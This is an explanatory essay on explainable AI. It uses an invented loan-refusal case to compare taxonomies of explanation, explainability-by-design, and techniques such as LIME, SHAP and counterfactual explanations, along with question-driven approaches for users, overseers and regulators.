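# What kinds of explanation AI systems should give: taxonomies of explanation, explainability-by-design, and oversight by users and regulators

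## What counts as an explanation, and who needs one

Automated systems now help to assess credit, grade exams, screen patients and allocate school places, and the people who make these decisions or are affected by them often ask for an explanation. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to supply one. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, trace it to the 1970s, when researchers worked on expert systems, rule-based programs whose rules had become too complex for users to follow. They date its revival to 2016, when neural networks, which learn their own internal rules from data, needed new explanation tools and the European Union had just adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

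### A refused loan

*A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2024) works through an invented but realistic case in which Alex, who lives in the UK, applies for a loan on a bank's website. The bank asks about Alex's income and living habits and obtains a credit score from a credit reference agency, a company that keeps records of how people have repaid their debts. The bank's system approves applications above one threshold, rejects those below another and sends the rest to an officer. The acceptance threshold for this loan is 750, and Alex's score is 715, lowered by two late payments and one missed payment. The system refuses the application, and a credit officer later reviews and confirms the refusal.

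Alex wants to know why the bank refused, whether the payment records are correct and what to do next. People in this position want an explanation that helps them seek recourse or contest the result, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), while people who make decisions with a system's help need to know how far to trust it.

The credit officer has to check whether the credit report belongs to Alex, which rule the system applied, and whether a smaller or different loan was possible. The agency calculated the score in October 2020 and the officer reviewed the case in February 2021, so something may have changed in between. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes two versions of this job. A human "in the loop" validates every output before anyone acts on it, and a human "on the loop" monitors the system and can stop it.

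The bank's auditor treats Alex's file mainly as a sample case, checking whether someone can trace the refusal through the records to the data and rules behind it, and whether a qualified person carried out the review. The regulator wants to know how the system treats applicants in general, including whether it discriminates unlawfully. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, cites guidance from insurance supervisors that auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than customers do.

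In practice, explanations have often gone to engineers and data scientists rather than to any of these four. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) drew on interviews with organisations that used XAI techniques and found that these two groups were the main consumers of explanations of individual outputs, which they used to check models before release. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds managers, clients, affected people, auditors and regulators to the audience once a system is in use.

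### The basic terms

An explanation is a statement that gives a particular recipient details or reasons relating to an output or decision. Under the definition in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022), the statement should help the recipient understand the decision or the process behind it and, where necessary, take action, such as contesting the decision. A printout of a scoring model's internal weights probably wouldn't help Alex do either, though it might help an engineer do both.

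Huynh and colleagues use "decision" to mean any output that a system produces from one or more data points. By this definition, the score of 715 is already a decision, and the refusal is another. Lawyers usually also consider how the output affects a person.

The decision pipeline is all the data sources, models, business rules and human steps that lead to a decision. Alex's starts with the application form and the agency's report. A matching step then uses the electoral register to link the report to the right person, followed by the score, the threshold and the officer's review. Alex is the affected person, the person the system decides about. The officer is an overseer, a person whose job is to watch, check or override a system while it is in use.

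Two organisations may share the responsibility for explaining. The provider develops a system and the deployer uses it to make decisions. In the example, the bank is the deployer, and the agency is the scoring model's provider if it developed the model. (*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) discusses a draft of the EU's AI Act that still said "user" instead of "deployer", the term in the final law.) A deployer cannot easily explain a system it does not understand. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

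There is much less agreement about what "explainability" means. US regulatory agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses it to mean that the people affected can understand how an outcome came about. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) defines it as the degree to which a human can understand the reasons for a system's decisions, and reserves "XAI" for the methods that produce explanations. For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, explainability concerns why a model gave an output and interpretability concerns how. The US standards body NIST reverses these definitions, and Beaudouin and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms. Some of these differences are only in vocabulary, but a bank could meet the US regulators' definition with a formula that doesn't help Alex understand the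 outcome.

### Four distinctions

The bank can give an explanation before it decides (*ex ante*) or afterwards (*ex post*). Before Alex applies, the bank can describe only in general terms what information the system will use, how the system will use it and what may follow. That helps Alex decide whether to apply. The bank can point to particular late payments only after the refusal, and someone who wants to correct or contest the result needs that detail.

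A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns a model's behaviour as a whole. Beaudouin and colleagues count as global both the disclosure of source code and training data, which a court might need after an accident, and a simple overview such as Google's public account of how its search works. In credit decisions, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, while individual customers mostly want local ones. Alex cannot tell from a global account which payment counted, and a regulator who sees only Alex's letter cannot detect a pattern across thousands of refusals.

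Most XAI methods explain a model, which is only one component of the pipeline. Huynh and colleagues argue that an explanation also has to cover what happened before and after the model ran. Suppose the matching step had attached another person's missed payment to Alex's file. An accurate explanation of the scoring model would show that the missed payment lowered the score, but nobody would notice the mistake unless someone asked where the payment record came from. Some pipelines contain no opaque model. English councils, for example, allocate school places with partly automated systems that apply each school's published admission criteria, and many disappointed parents still phone to ask what happened.

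The hardest distinction to maintain is between cause and justification. A causal explanation describes how the system arrived at Alex's refusal, which is that these records produced a score below 750. A justification gives grounds for thinking the refusal right, for instance that missed payments are good evidence of trouble with future ones and that lenders have a duty to lend responsibly. If a model marked applicants down for their postcode, a truthful causal explanation would show that the decision was hard to justify. A bank could also offer respectable grounds for a refusal that had nothing to do with what the model computed. Tsakalakis and colleagues link justification to the question "why" and transparency to the question "how", and report some indication that end users pay more attention to "why". But in ordinary English, "why was I refused?" can be a request for either the causes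 or the justification, and a reply can switch between them without either party noticing.

### How to build a taxonomy of explanations

Each distinction sorts explanations along one line. A taxonomy combines several, so that an organisation can work out which explanations it owes, spot duplicates and notice what is missing. The standard method comes from research on information systems. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, define a taxonomy T as a set of n dimensions, each with at least two characteristics:

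T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

Here Dᵢ is a dimension, Cᵢⱼ is one of its characteristics and kᵢ is the number of characteristics it has. The characteristics in a dimension must be mutually exclusive and cover every case, so each object has exactly one of them. A small taxonomy for the bank might be {Timing (before, after), Coverage (one output, whole model)}, and Alex's refusal letter would belong under "after" and "one output". Adding the other two distinctions as dimensions would give sixteen possible combinations.

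The designer of a taxonomy starts with its purpose and derives from it what Nickerson and colleagues call a meta-characteristic, the overarching feature from which all the others must follow. In their example, a designer classifying computers for buyers who care about processing power looks at processors and memory, but for buyers who care about what they can do with the machine, the designer looks at how people interact with it. The designer then sets the conditions for stopping and chooses whether to start from cases or concepts. Starting from cases means finding what they have in common and grouping those features into dimensions, which suits a designer with plenty of data but little understanding of the field. Starting from concepts means proposing dimensions and looking for cases that fit them, which suits a designer who understands the field well but has little data.

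After each round, the designer checks the stopping conditions and, if they are not met, does another round, perhaps by the other route. Some conditions are objective; for example, the last round must not have added, merged or split any dimensions or characteristics. Others require the designer to judge whether the taxonomy is concise, able to tell objects apart, comprehensive, extendable and useful for understanding those objects.

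Tsakalakis and colleagues followed this method to categorise the information an organisation needs to meet its duties to explain. They drew requirements from the rules governing two cases, loan applications and school places, and grouped them into dimensions, which they then compared with the research literature and rearranged. They stopped at nine dimensions, the most that the rule of thumb "seven plus or minus two" allows. The result does not meet the strict definition above, because one explanation may serve several goals at once and so have more than one characteristic on the same dimension. They call it a typology and do not claim that it is exhaustive. That caution is sensible, because a scheme that has stopped changing is settled only for the cases its designers examined, and theirs came only from finance and education.

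Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2022), in *An update for taxonomy designers*, reviewed 160 articles that built taxonomies. Of these, 77% used the method of Nickerson and colleagues, but only 22% reported the building process fully enough to pass all seven of the reviewers' transparency checks. Evaluation was also rarer than it should be, with only 56 of the 164 articles in the full sample evaluating a taxonomy. These gaps make it harder to judge how much confidence the method deserves. Kundisch and colleagues add that there is no single right meta-characteristic, because people can view the same thing differently. An engineer may reasonably sort explanations by the technique that computes them, and a compliance lawyer by the rule that requires them. The choice between their schemes depends on what the explanations are for.

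### Two meanings of "by design"

Writers use "by design" in two different senses. One refers to an interpretable model, which is simple enough in form that a trained person can follow how it reaches an output. Beaudouin and colleagues write of incorporating explainability by design into the model itself, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list decision trees, which follow a series of if-then rules, among inherently interpretable models. The usual alternative to an interpretable model is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output.

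Engineers can also plan a system from the start so that it can produce the explanations required of it. Huynh and colleagues call this explainability-by-design, by analogy with "privacy by design", and contrast it with adding explanations afterwards. The model inside such a system may or may not be readable. *Explainability by design* (Moreau and Huynh, 2022) lists five sample questions that the system should be able to answer. A readable model could by itself answer only one of them, about the factors that influenced a decision. The rest concern a user's consent, the checks on a model before its release, how to correct data, and whether the application complies with the organisation's rules for handling data.

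Either can be achieved without the other. A bank could score Alex with a short decision tree and keep no record of where the missed payment came from. The records that Tsakalakis and colleagues designed for the loan case could link that payment to a particular credit report but did not show how much weight each factor carried in the decision.

### Five views and four disputed questions

People who agree on all these terms still disagree about what an explanation is for. Many XAI researchers assume that an explanation should show how the model reached its output. A second group, which draws on the social sciences, wants it to answer the recipient's question. Tsakalakis and colleagues start from the duty to explain, which may come from law, official guidance or company policy, and classify explanations by the duty they serve. Others want organisations to use models that people can read directly,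 at least when the stakes are high. Some hold that justification, records and tests matter more than explanation.

Four disputed questions test these views. Do explanations accurately describe what the system did? Do they help an overseer, such as the bank's credit officer, catch the system's mistakes? Can someone in Alex's position use them to challenge a refusal? And do they give auditors and regulators what they need to hold the bank to account?

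## The first view: explain how the model reached its output

### The case for explaining the model

In Alex's case, bank staff can read the application form, the credit report and the rule that sets the acceptance threshold at 750. But if the scoring model is a neural network, they cannot tell from reading it how the payment records became a score of 715. On the first view, an explanation should supply this missing step by reporting how the inputs became the output, and the natural way to classify explanations is by the technique that produces them.

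Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, because it represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand. People cannot understand a complex model directly, so they need a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it. Organisations still use complex models because they often predict more accurately on large datasets, although advocates of interpretable models dispute how often this happens.

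The practical argument is that explanations expose faults that accuracy tests miss. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94% of the test posts. Explanations of single outputs showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The paper also cites a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. An explanation of a prediction would list the ID number as a factor, and a doctor would see at once that something was wrong.

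These examples mainly show that explanations help developers, who know what a model should rely on. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, extends the argument to people like Alex. If a lender's system refused someone a loan because of a proxy for skin colour, that person should be able to recognise that they were treated unfairly. A justification would not reveal the proxy, because it does not have to describe what the model computed.

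### How researchers sort the techniques

Most taxonomies distinguish post-hoc techniques from models that are interpretable from the start, also called "ante-hoc" explainable models. The distinction depends partly on a model's size, since a person can follow a decision tree with six branches, but one with thousands may need a post-hoc explanation.

Most taxonomies also separate local from global techniques. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, gives two examples of global techniques. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one factor varies, and permutation importance measures how much a factor matters by randomly shuffling its values. Some researchers add a level between local and global for explanations of a group of cases.

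Another common distinction is how much access a technique needs to the model. A model-agnostic technique works on any model because it only requires feeding in inputs and observing outputs. The bank could use one on the credit agency's model without seeing its code. A model-specific technique uses the internals of a particular kind of model, such as a neural network's gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

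Finally, techniques differ in the form of their result. The entries for Alex below are invented.

| Form of result | What it contains | What Alex might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A number for each input's share in the output | Late payments: −39.5 points |
| Rule | Conditions that lead to an output | Applicants with late payments and a short credit history score below 750 |
| Example | A similar or typical case | The anonymised file of a similar applicant whom the bank also refused |
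| Substitute model | A simpler model that approximates the original | A short decision tree that reproduces most of the agency's scores |
| Counterfactual | A change in the inputs that would have led to a different output | Without the late payments, the score would have been 756 |

### Attribution with LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the technique that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple model around a single case. To explain how a classifier labelled a post, the program makes thousands of copies with random words removed and records the classifier's output for each. It gives more weight to the copies closest to the original and fits a weighted sum of a few words to the results. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME selects

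ξ(x) = arg min over g in G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)]

where f is the original model, g is a candidate from a family G of simple models, and πₓ measures closeness to the case x. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. LIME therefore trades accuracy against simplicity.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of their method. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", hiding patches of the picture cannot reveal the reason, because every patch has that tone. If the model's behaviour is far from linear even for inputs similar to the one being explained, a weighted sum may not describe it faithfully.

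SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the input factors, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for this case and a baseline. The attribution for factor i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all factors, S is any set of factors that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the factors in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The second is the change in the output when i is added to S. An attribution is therefore a factor's average effect on the output over every order in which the factors could be added.

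Suppose that Alex differs from a reference applicant in only two ways: late payments (counting the missed payment among them) and a short credit history. The invented scores are:

| Factors taken from Alex's file | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither (the reference applicant) | 760 |
| Late payments only | 722 |
| Short history only | 756 |
| Both (Alex) | 715 |

Two factors can arrive in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half:

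φ(late payments) = ½(722 − 760) + ½(715 − 756) = ½(−38) + ½(−41) = −39.5

φ(short history) = ½(756 − 760) + ½(715 − 722) = ½(−4) + ½(−7) = −5.5

The two attributions add up to −45, the full drop from 760 to 715. On their own, the factors lower the output by 38 and 4 points, or 42 in total. The model subtracts another 3 points when they occur together, and SHAP splits those points equally between them.

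Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The baseline and the attributions sum to the model's output, a factor missing from the case receives zero, and a factor's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other factors. LIME is also additive, but with its original settings it can violate the first or third property. Lundberg and Lee also derive settings that make a LIME-style fit produce Shapley values.

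The theorem doesn't settle what to compare Alex with. If the reference applicant also had a short history, the baseline would be 756, late payments would receive −41 and the short history would receive zero, even though the model and Alex's file were the same. In standard SHAP the baseline is the model's expected output when no factors are known. Users usually estimate it from a sample of data, so the choice of sample also affects the values. The number of scores required grows quickly, from four for two factors to more than a million for twenty, so in practice programs estimate the values from samples.

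Alex would gain 41 points without the late payments, though the SHAP value of −39.5 is easy to misread as a gain of 39.5. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that this simple reading works in an additive model, where each factor has the same effect whatever the others are, because a factor's SHAP value then depends on that factor alone. Most complex models are not additive, and the gap between the SHAP value and the actual change can be much larger than the 1.5 points here.

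### Counterfactuals as a search

Alex may care more about what would have led to an approval than about how much each factor contributed to a 45-point drop. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling applicants what would have changed the decision. In their example, a lender refuses someone a loan and explains that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. The three researchers want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and they argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

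Their method is a search for the nearest input that gives the desired output:

arg min over x′, max over λ of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, x′ is an altered version, y′ is the desired output and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises alterations that miss the desired output, and the second penalises large alterations. A program solves for x′ repeatedly, increasing λ until the output is close enough to y′.

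The explanation depends heavily on how the designer defines distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people in the data typically differ on factor k. A change therefore counts as small if differences of that size are common. This formula also tends to give answers that alter only a few factors, which makes them easier to read.

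They tested several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For each student, they searched for changes that would bring the prediction up or down to the average. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With an ordinary squared distance, the search raised the grade-point average to 8.4. With the recommended distance, it left the grade-point average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9. Both changes would bring the model's prediction to the average, but only the second could have meant anything to the student, because the usual American grade scale stops at about 4.

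The same experiment showed that a counterfactual can reveal discrimination but cannot rule it out. For the Black students in the published examples, the nearest counterfactual changed their race as well as their exam score, so the prediction depended on race. But race may still have played a part when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because each counterfactual describes only some of the factors the output depends on.

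In Alex's case, the search can be done by hand. A longer credit history alone would give a score of 722, which is still below the threshold of 750. Removing only the late payments would give 756, so the bank would have approved the loan. Changing both would give 760 but alter more than necessary. The explanation is therefore: "If your file had shown no late payments, your score would have been 756 and we would have approved your application." If the threshold had been 755, someone who added the late payments' SHAP value of 39.5 to Alex's score of 715 would have got 754.5 and wrongly predicted a refusal.

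Alex cannot go back and pay on time. Wachter and colleagues accept that a single counterfactual may rest on correct facts that the person cannot change, and they recommend offering several different ones. But if the payment record is wrong, even this counterfactual is useful, because Alex can see from it which entry to check.

Counterfactuals may not belong to the first view. Wachter and colleagues placed them outside earlier taxonomies because "explanation" had usually meant an account of an algorithm's internal logic, whereas a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on external facts. The same could be said of LIME and model-agnostic SHAP. Two models that gave the same output for every input would receive identical SHAP values, even if their internal workings were quite different. "How the model reached its output" can refer to the model's internal workings or to how its output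 varies with its input, and the best-known techniques mostly describe the latter.

### Why the taxonomies disagree

Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that presented or discussed taxonomies of XAI methods, and found four ways of constructing one:

- By functioning, meaning how a technique extracts information from a model, for example by altering inputs. Speith thinks this suits people who develop new techniques.
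- By result, such as an attribution or an example, which suits people choosing a technique for an application.
- By separate conceptual dimensions, chiefly post-hoc or ante-hoc, local or global, and model-specific or model-agnostic. This gives a good overview of the field.
- By a mixture, which begins with some of those dimensions and then divides techniques into simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Papers of this kind cover many techniques and can help newcomers.

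Some of the terms are confusing. "Explanation by simplification" means building a substitute model, but a reader could easily take it to mean simplifying the original. The papers also disagree on the main categories, and one lists more than thirty dimensions, too many for an overview.

More seriously, the taxonomies classify the same technique differently. Speith found LIME classified under surrogate (substitute) models, simplification and feature importance. One paper treated counterfactuals as local explanations and another as explanations by example. In the mixed taxonomies, the four final categories look mutually exclusive, but LIME arguably fits all of them. This breaks Nickerson and colleagues' rule that each object should have exactly one characteristic in a dimension.

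Taxonomies classify the same method differently partly because of careless sorting, but also because their categories overlap. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce a simple additive model whose terms are the attributions, so a substitute model and a set of attributions can be the same thing described in two ways. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) lists SHAP as a surrogate model and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists it as feature attribution, and both classifications are defensible. Speith's own taxonomy handles this overlap by making functioning, result and output format separate dimensions and allowing a technique to have several results. Speith also proposes a searchable database of classified techniques and a decision tree of questions to help people choose a technique.

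Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, tried to merge the existing schemes. They analysed more than 70 surveys, collected the properties used to distinguish techniques, and combined synonyms such as "model-agnostic", "pedagogical" and "black-box" into single categories. They then arranged the properties to follow the steps of building an explanation system. The first branch defines the problem, including the model's task and how interpretable the model already is. The second covers the inputs and outputs of the component that produces explanations, and whether users can interact with it. The third contains measures of quality, some of which require human judges.

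Their scheme is more thorough than those it combines, and they used it to classify more than 50 techniques. Taxonomies continued to proliferate, and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) proposed another, citing misleading names as one of the difficulties. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, points out that hybrid techniques, such as a counterfactual search guided by attributions, can still have several valid labels.

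### What the techniques leave out

Every technique described here takes the model's inputs as given. If the matching step had put another person's payments on Alex's file, the attribution would still be −39.5 and the counterfactual would still give 756, but neither would show where the records came from.

These methods also don't explain the threshold. SHAP divides up the difference between 760 and 715, and would divide it in the same way if the bank had set the threshold at 700 and approved the loan. The counterfactual search uses 750 as its target but doesn't explain why the bank uses that figure. Someone at the bank chose it, perhaps after weighing expected losses against lost business, and no analysis of the scoring model can recover that reasoning. Nor can it recover the credit officer's reasons for confirming the refusal.

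Defenders of the first view can fairly reply that they set out to explain the model, and that the bank can add other records. Zhong's framework is meant to connect the model explanation with those records. It describes an explanation as a sequence of steps that interpret the data, the model and the output, then combine the findings into an account for a particular recipient. At each step, a record preserves the sources, assumptions and limitations behind a claim. Zhong adds that describing an explanation this way does not show that it is faithful or that anyone understood it.

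The bank would still have to decide what to tell Alex, and a taxonomy of techniques gives it little help. Schwalbe and Finzel say designers should begin with the requirements of the particular use, but they leave analyzing those requirements, including the recipient's background, outside their scope. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) similarly observes that the taxonomies Speith reviewed mainly distinguish ways of explaining models and decisions, not the things users want to understand. An engineer looking for a fault in the scoring model may well want the SHAP values, while Alex may only want to know whose late payments they were.

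## The second view: answer the question the recipient is asking

Supporters of the second view start from questions like the one Alex asked about whose late payments were on the file. They define an explanation as an answer to someone's question, so they conclude that the kinds of explanation should match the kinds of question people ask.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) illustrates the point with someone who asks why Elizabeth opened a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the person expected her to leave it closed. It doesn't help someone who wondered why she hadn't turned on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. The answer is true in both cases, so being true isn't enough to make it a good explanation. Similarly, a bank could send every applicant an accurate list of attributions and still leave many of their questions unanswered.

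Miller also doubts that XAI researchers should decide what a good explanation looks like. Most of them have relied on their own intuitions, and the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

### From MYCIN to types of question

The idea is as old as the field. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections, stored medical knowledge as if-then rules. When the program requested a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. After a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that led to it. Chari (2024), in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, calls such explanations trace-based because they replay the program's steps.

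The replay was accurate, but it often left out what the doctor wanted to know. William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching, showed the problem in 1983 with a rule against giving tetracycline to young children. A student could see that the program had followed the rule, but not that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth, because nobody had put that reason into the program. William Swartout found the same problem in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. He built a new version that recorded the medical principles behind its code, so it could justify its advice as well as retrace it. Users of both programs had asked "why" and were told the cause when they may have wanted a justification. Alex would be in the same position if the bank replied only that its system refuses scores below 750.

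Brian Lim and Anind Dey later collected people's questions instead of guessing them. They showed people scenarios involving context-aware applications, which respond to a user's surroundings or activity, and sorted the questions they would ask into types. According to the summary in *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), people asked what information went in and what came out, why the application did something, why it did not do something else, how it worked, and what it would do if the situation changed. Some questions were about how certain the application was, or how to control it.

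In a separate experiment in 2009, Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami tested whether the type of explanation made a difference. They showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with different automatically generated explanations, then tested their understanding. Explanations of why the system had acted as it did led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had not acted differently led to lower understanding, although people still performed adequately. But the researchers chose which explanations each person saw, so the experiment didn't measure which ones people would have asked for.

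### How people explain things to each other

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain events in everyday life. One main finding is that these explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened instead of Q. Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil.

The philosopher Peter Lipton's rule for answering such a question is to cite something that helped cause the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Miller applies it to a program that identifies spiders, beetles, bees and flies in pictures. If someone asks why the program labelled a picture "fly" instead of "beetle", mentioning the animal's six legs is pointless, because beetles also have six. In Miller's simplified table, flies have five eyes and beetles two, so the number of eyes answers the question,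 and the explainer doesn't need to list everything that makes an animal a fly.

Miller also reports a distinction between three kinds of contrast, and Alex could ask about any of them:

- Why did the bank refuse me instead of approving me? The bank has to compare Alex's score with the threshold.
- Why did it refuse me when it approved my sister? The bank would need to compare two files, and might not be free to discuss the sister's.
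- Why did it refuse me this year when it approved me last year? The answer could be a new late payment, a new model or a higher threshold.

Philosophers have not settled whether every explanation is contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts it and argues that traditional theories could handle contrasts anyway. Some questions seem to come from plain curiosity, with no foil in mind. The practical case for contrastive explanations is easier to defend, because they address one event and are simpler to produce than a full account of a model.

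Everyday explanations are also selective. Any event has many causes, and people choose one or two, often the abnormal ones. People explain the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* by citing a faulty seal and leave out the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. People also tend to find statistics unsatisfying unless they are given a cause that explains them. Miller's example is a student who asks why they got 50% in an exam and is told that most students got about 50%. A refused loan applicant would probably be similarly dissatisfied to hear that the bank refuses most people with a score of 715.

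Selecting only a few causes can leave people with a poorer understanding of the system, though. Miller describes an experiment by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, who gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in accuracy and completeness. People understood the system best when the explanations were both accurate and complete, even though these took more effort to use. Accurate but incomplete explanations were the least popular and prompted more requests for clarification. An explanation with one or two causes may therefore work best as a first answer, with more detail for those who want it.

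This fits Miller's further finding that explanation is social. It usually happens in conversation, and the explainer adjusts each answer to what the other person already believes. A person might ask why the program labelled a picture "spider", then how it counted the legs, then how it knows that spiders have eight. Miller therefore distinguishes finding the causes of an event from explaining it. Software that displays a chain of causes has found the causes but not explained the event, and most lay people could not interpret the chain.

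### A bank of questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (a different Miller) turned this idea into a tool for designers. They first listed the forms of explanation that existing XAI algorithms could produce and matched them with the questions they could answer, drawing on Lim and Dey's types. This gave them nine categories:

- what data the system learned from
- what its output means
- how well it performs
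- how it works overall
- why it gave this output
- why it did not give another
- what would happen if the input changed
- what would have to change to get a different output
- what could change without affecting the output

They then interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM. Each designer recalled questions from users and went through cards showing the categories. The interviews produced 170 questions, of which 124 fitted a category. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 because these applied only to particular products. From the remaining 24 they added questions to the bank, including how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and what results other people got.

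Designers often ranked "why" and "why not" highest and repeatedly put performance last, partly because lay users find accuracy figures hard to interpret. One designer, who worked on a supply-chain tool, said that users need to know why a delay is predicted because the reason determines what they do next. They can't do anything about the weather, but they may be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. Only three of the users' questions were about what would happen under different conditions, but few commercial products offered counterfactual explanations at the time, and the designers thought users would find them useful.

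The evidence is indirect because Liao and colleagues interviewed designers, all from one company, rather than users. Most of the products supported professional work, so no one in the interviews represented refused loan applicants. The researchers also started their nine categories from what algorithms could already do. The data category covers the model's training data, so Alex's question about whose payments are on the file has no obvious place.

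*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) builds a full design process around the questions. A team uses them to identify what users need, choose a technique, design the explanation and evaluate the result. The paper demonstrates the process on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

### The Explanation Ontology

An ontology, in computing, is a machine-readable description of concepts and the relations between them. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation Ontology*, built one that links each type of explanation to a sample question and to the information a system needs to answer it. They took nine types from the research literature:

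| Type | Sample question | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based | In what other situations did the system recommend this? | A similar earlier case |
| Contextual | What about the wider situation led to this? | Information beyond the explicit inputs |
| Contrastive | Why A instead of B? | The facts behind A and those that would have led to B |
| Counterfactual | What if this input were different? | The output for the changed inputs |
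| Everyday | Why does this make sense? | An account that fits the user's general knowledge |
| Scientific | Which studies support this? | Evidence from research |
| Simulation-based | What would happen if I followed this advice? | A simulation of a similar situation |
| Statistical | How often do people in this condition recover? | Figures on past outcomes |
| Trace-based | What steps led to this? | A record of the system's steps |

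The last column adds the most to a list of questions, because it shows a designer what to build or record before promising an answer. In Chari and colleagues' example, a doctor asks why a system recommends drug B over drug A. To answer, the system needs the patient's record, which shows that drug A is not enough, and a clinical guideline that recommends drug B instead.

The researchers also asked three diabetes specialists what they needed, then built a prototype and observed how clinicians reasoned about a complex patient. The clinicians needed everyday and contextual explanations more than half the time. The everyday explanations often drew on rules of thumb from clinical experience, which no attribution method would produce. Because so few specialists took part, the proportion is only a rough guide.

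Chari's thesis extends the list to fifteen. The additions cover the data used, the rationale for a decision, safety and performance, the effects on people, fairness, and responsibility. An explanation of responsibility would tell Alex who manages the system and whom to contact for a human review.

The thesis also includes a credit case based on anonymised applications for loans secured on people's homes. Data scientists receive general rules for approval, loan officers see typical customers, and customers learn which factors support approval and which would change the result. The case shows that the ontology can represent different answers for different people, but the designers decided which question each person would ask, and no customer took part.

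### Starting with the audience

Two taxonomies from 2025 put the recipient first. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) covers explanations that a language model writes on request. It adapts Schwalbe and Finzel's scheme and adds the audience and the goal of the explanation, both of which matter more when the same software can write for anyone. Designers define the context, then decide how to generate and present the explanation, and then evaluate it.

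Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for unusual events in drone images, such as a bus on a bike path. The operator wants to know why the event is abnormal, and the developer wants to know how the model detected it. A field agent asks what is happening and how to respond, while an auditor asks whether the decision followed policy. Nejadgholi and colleagues also list "decision subjects" as an audience, but their example includes no question from the people in the images.

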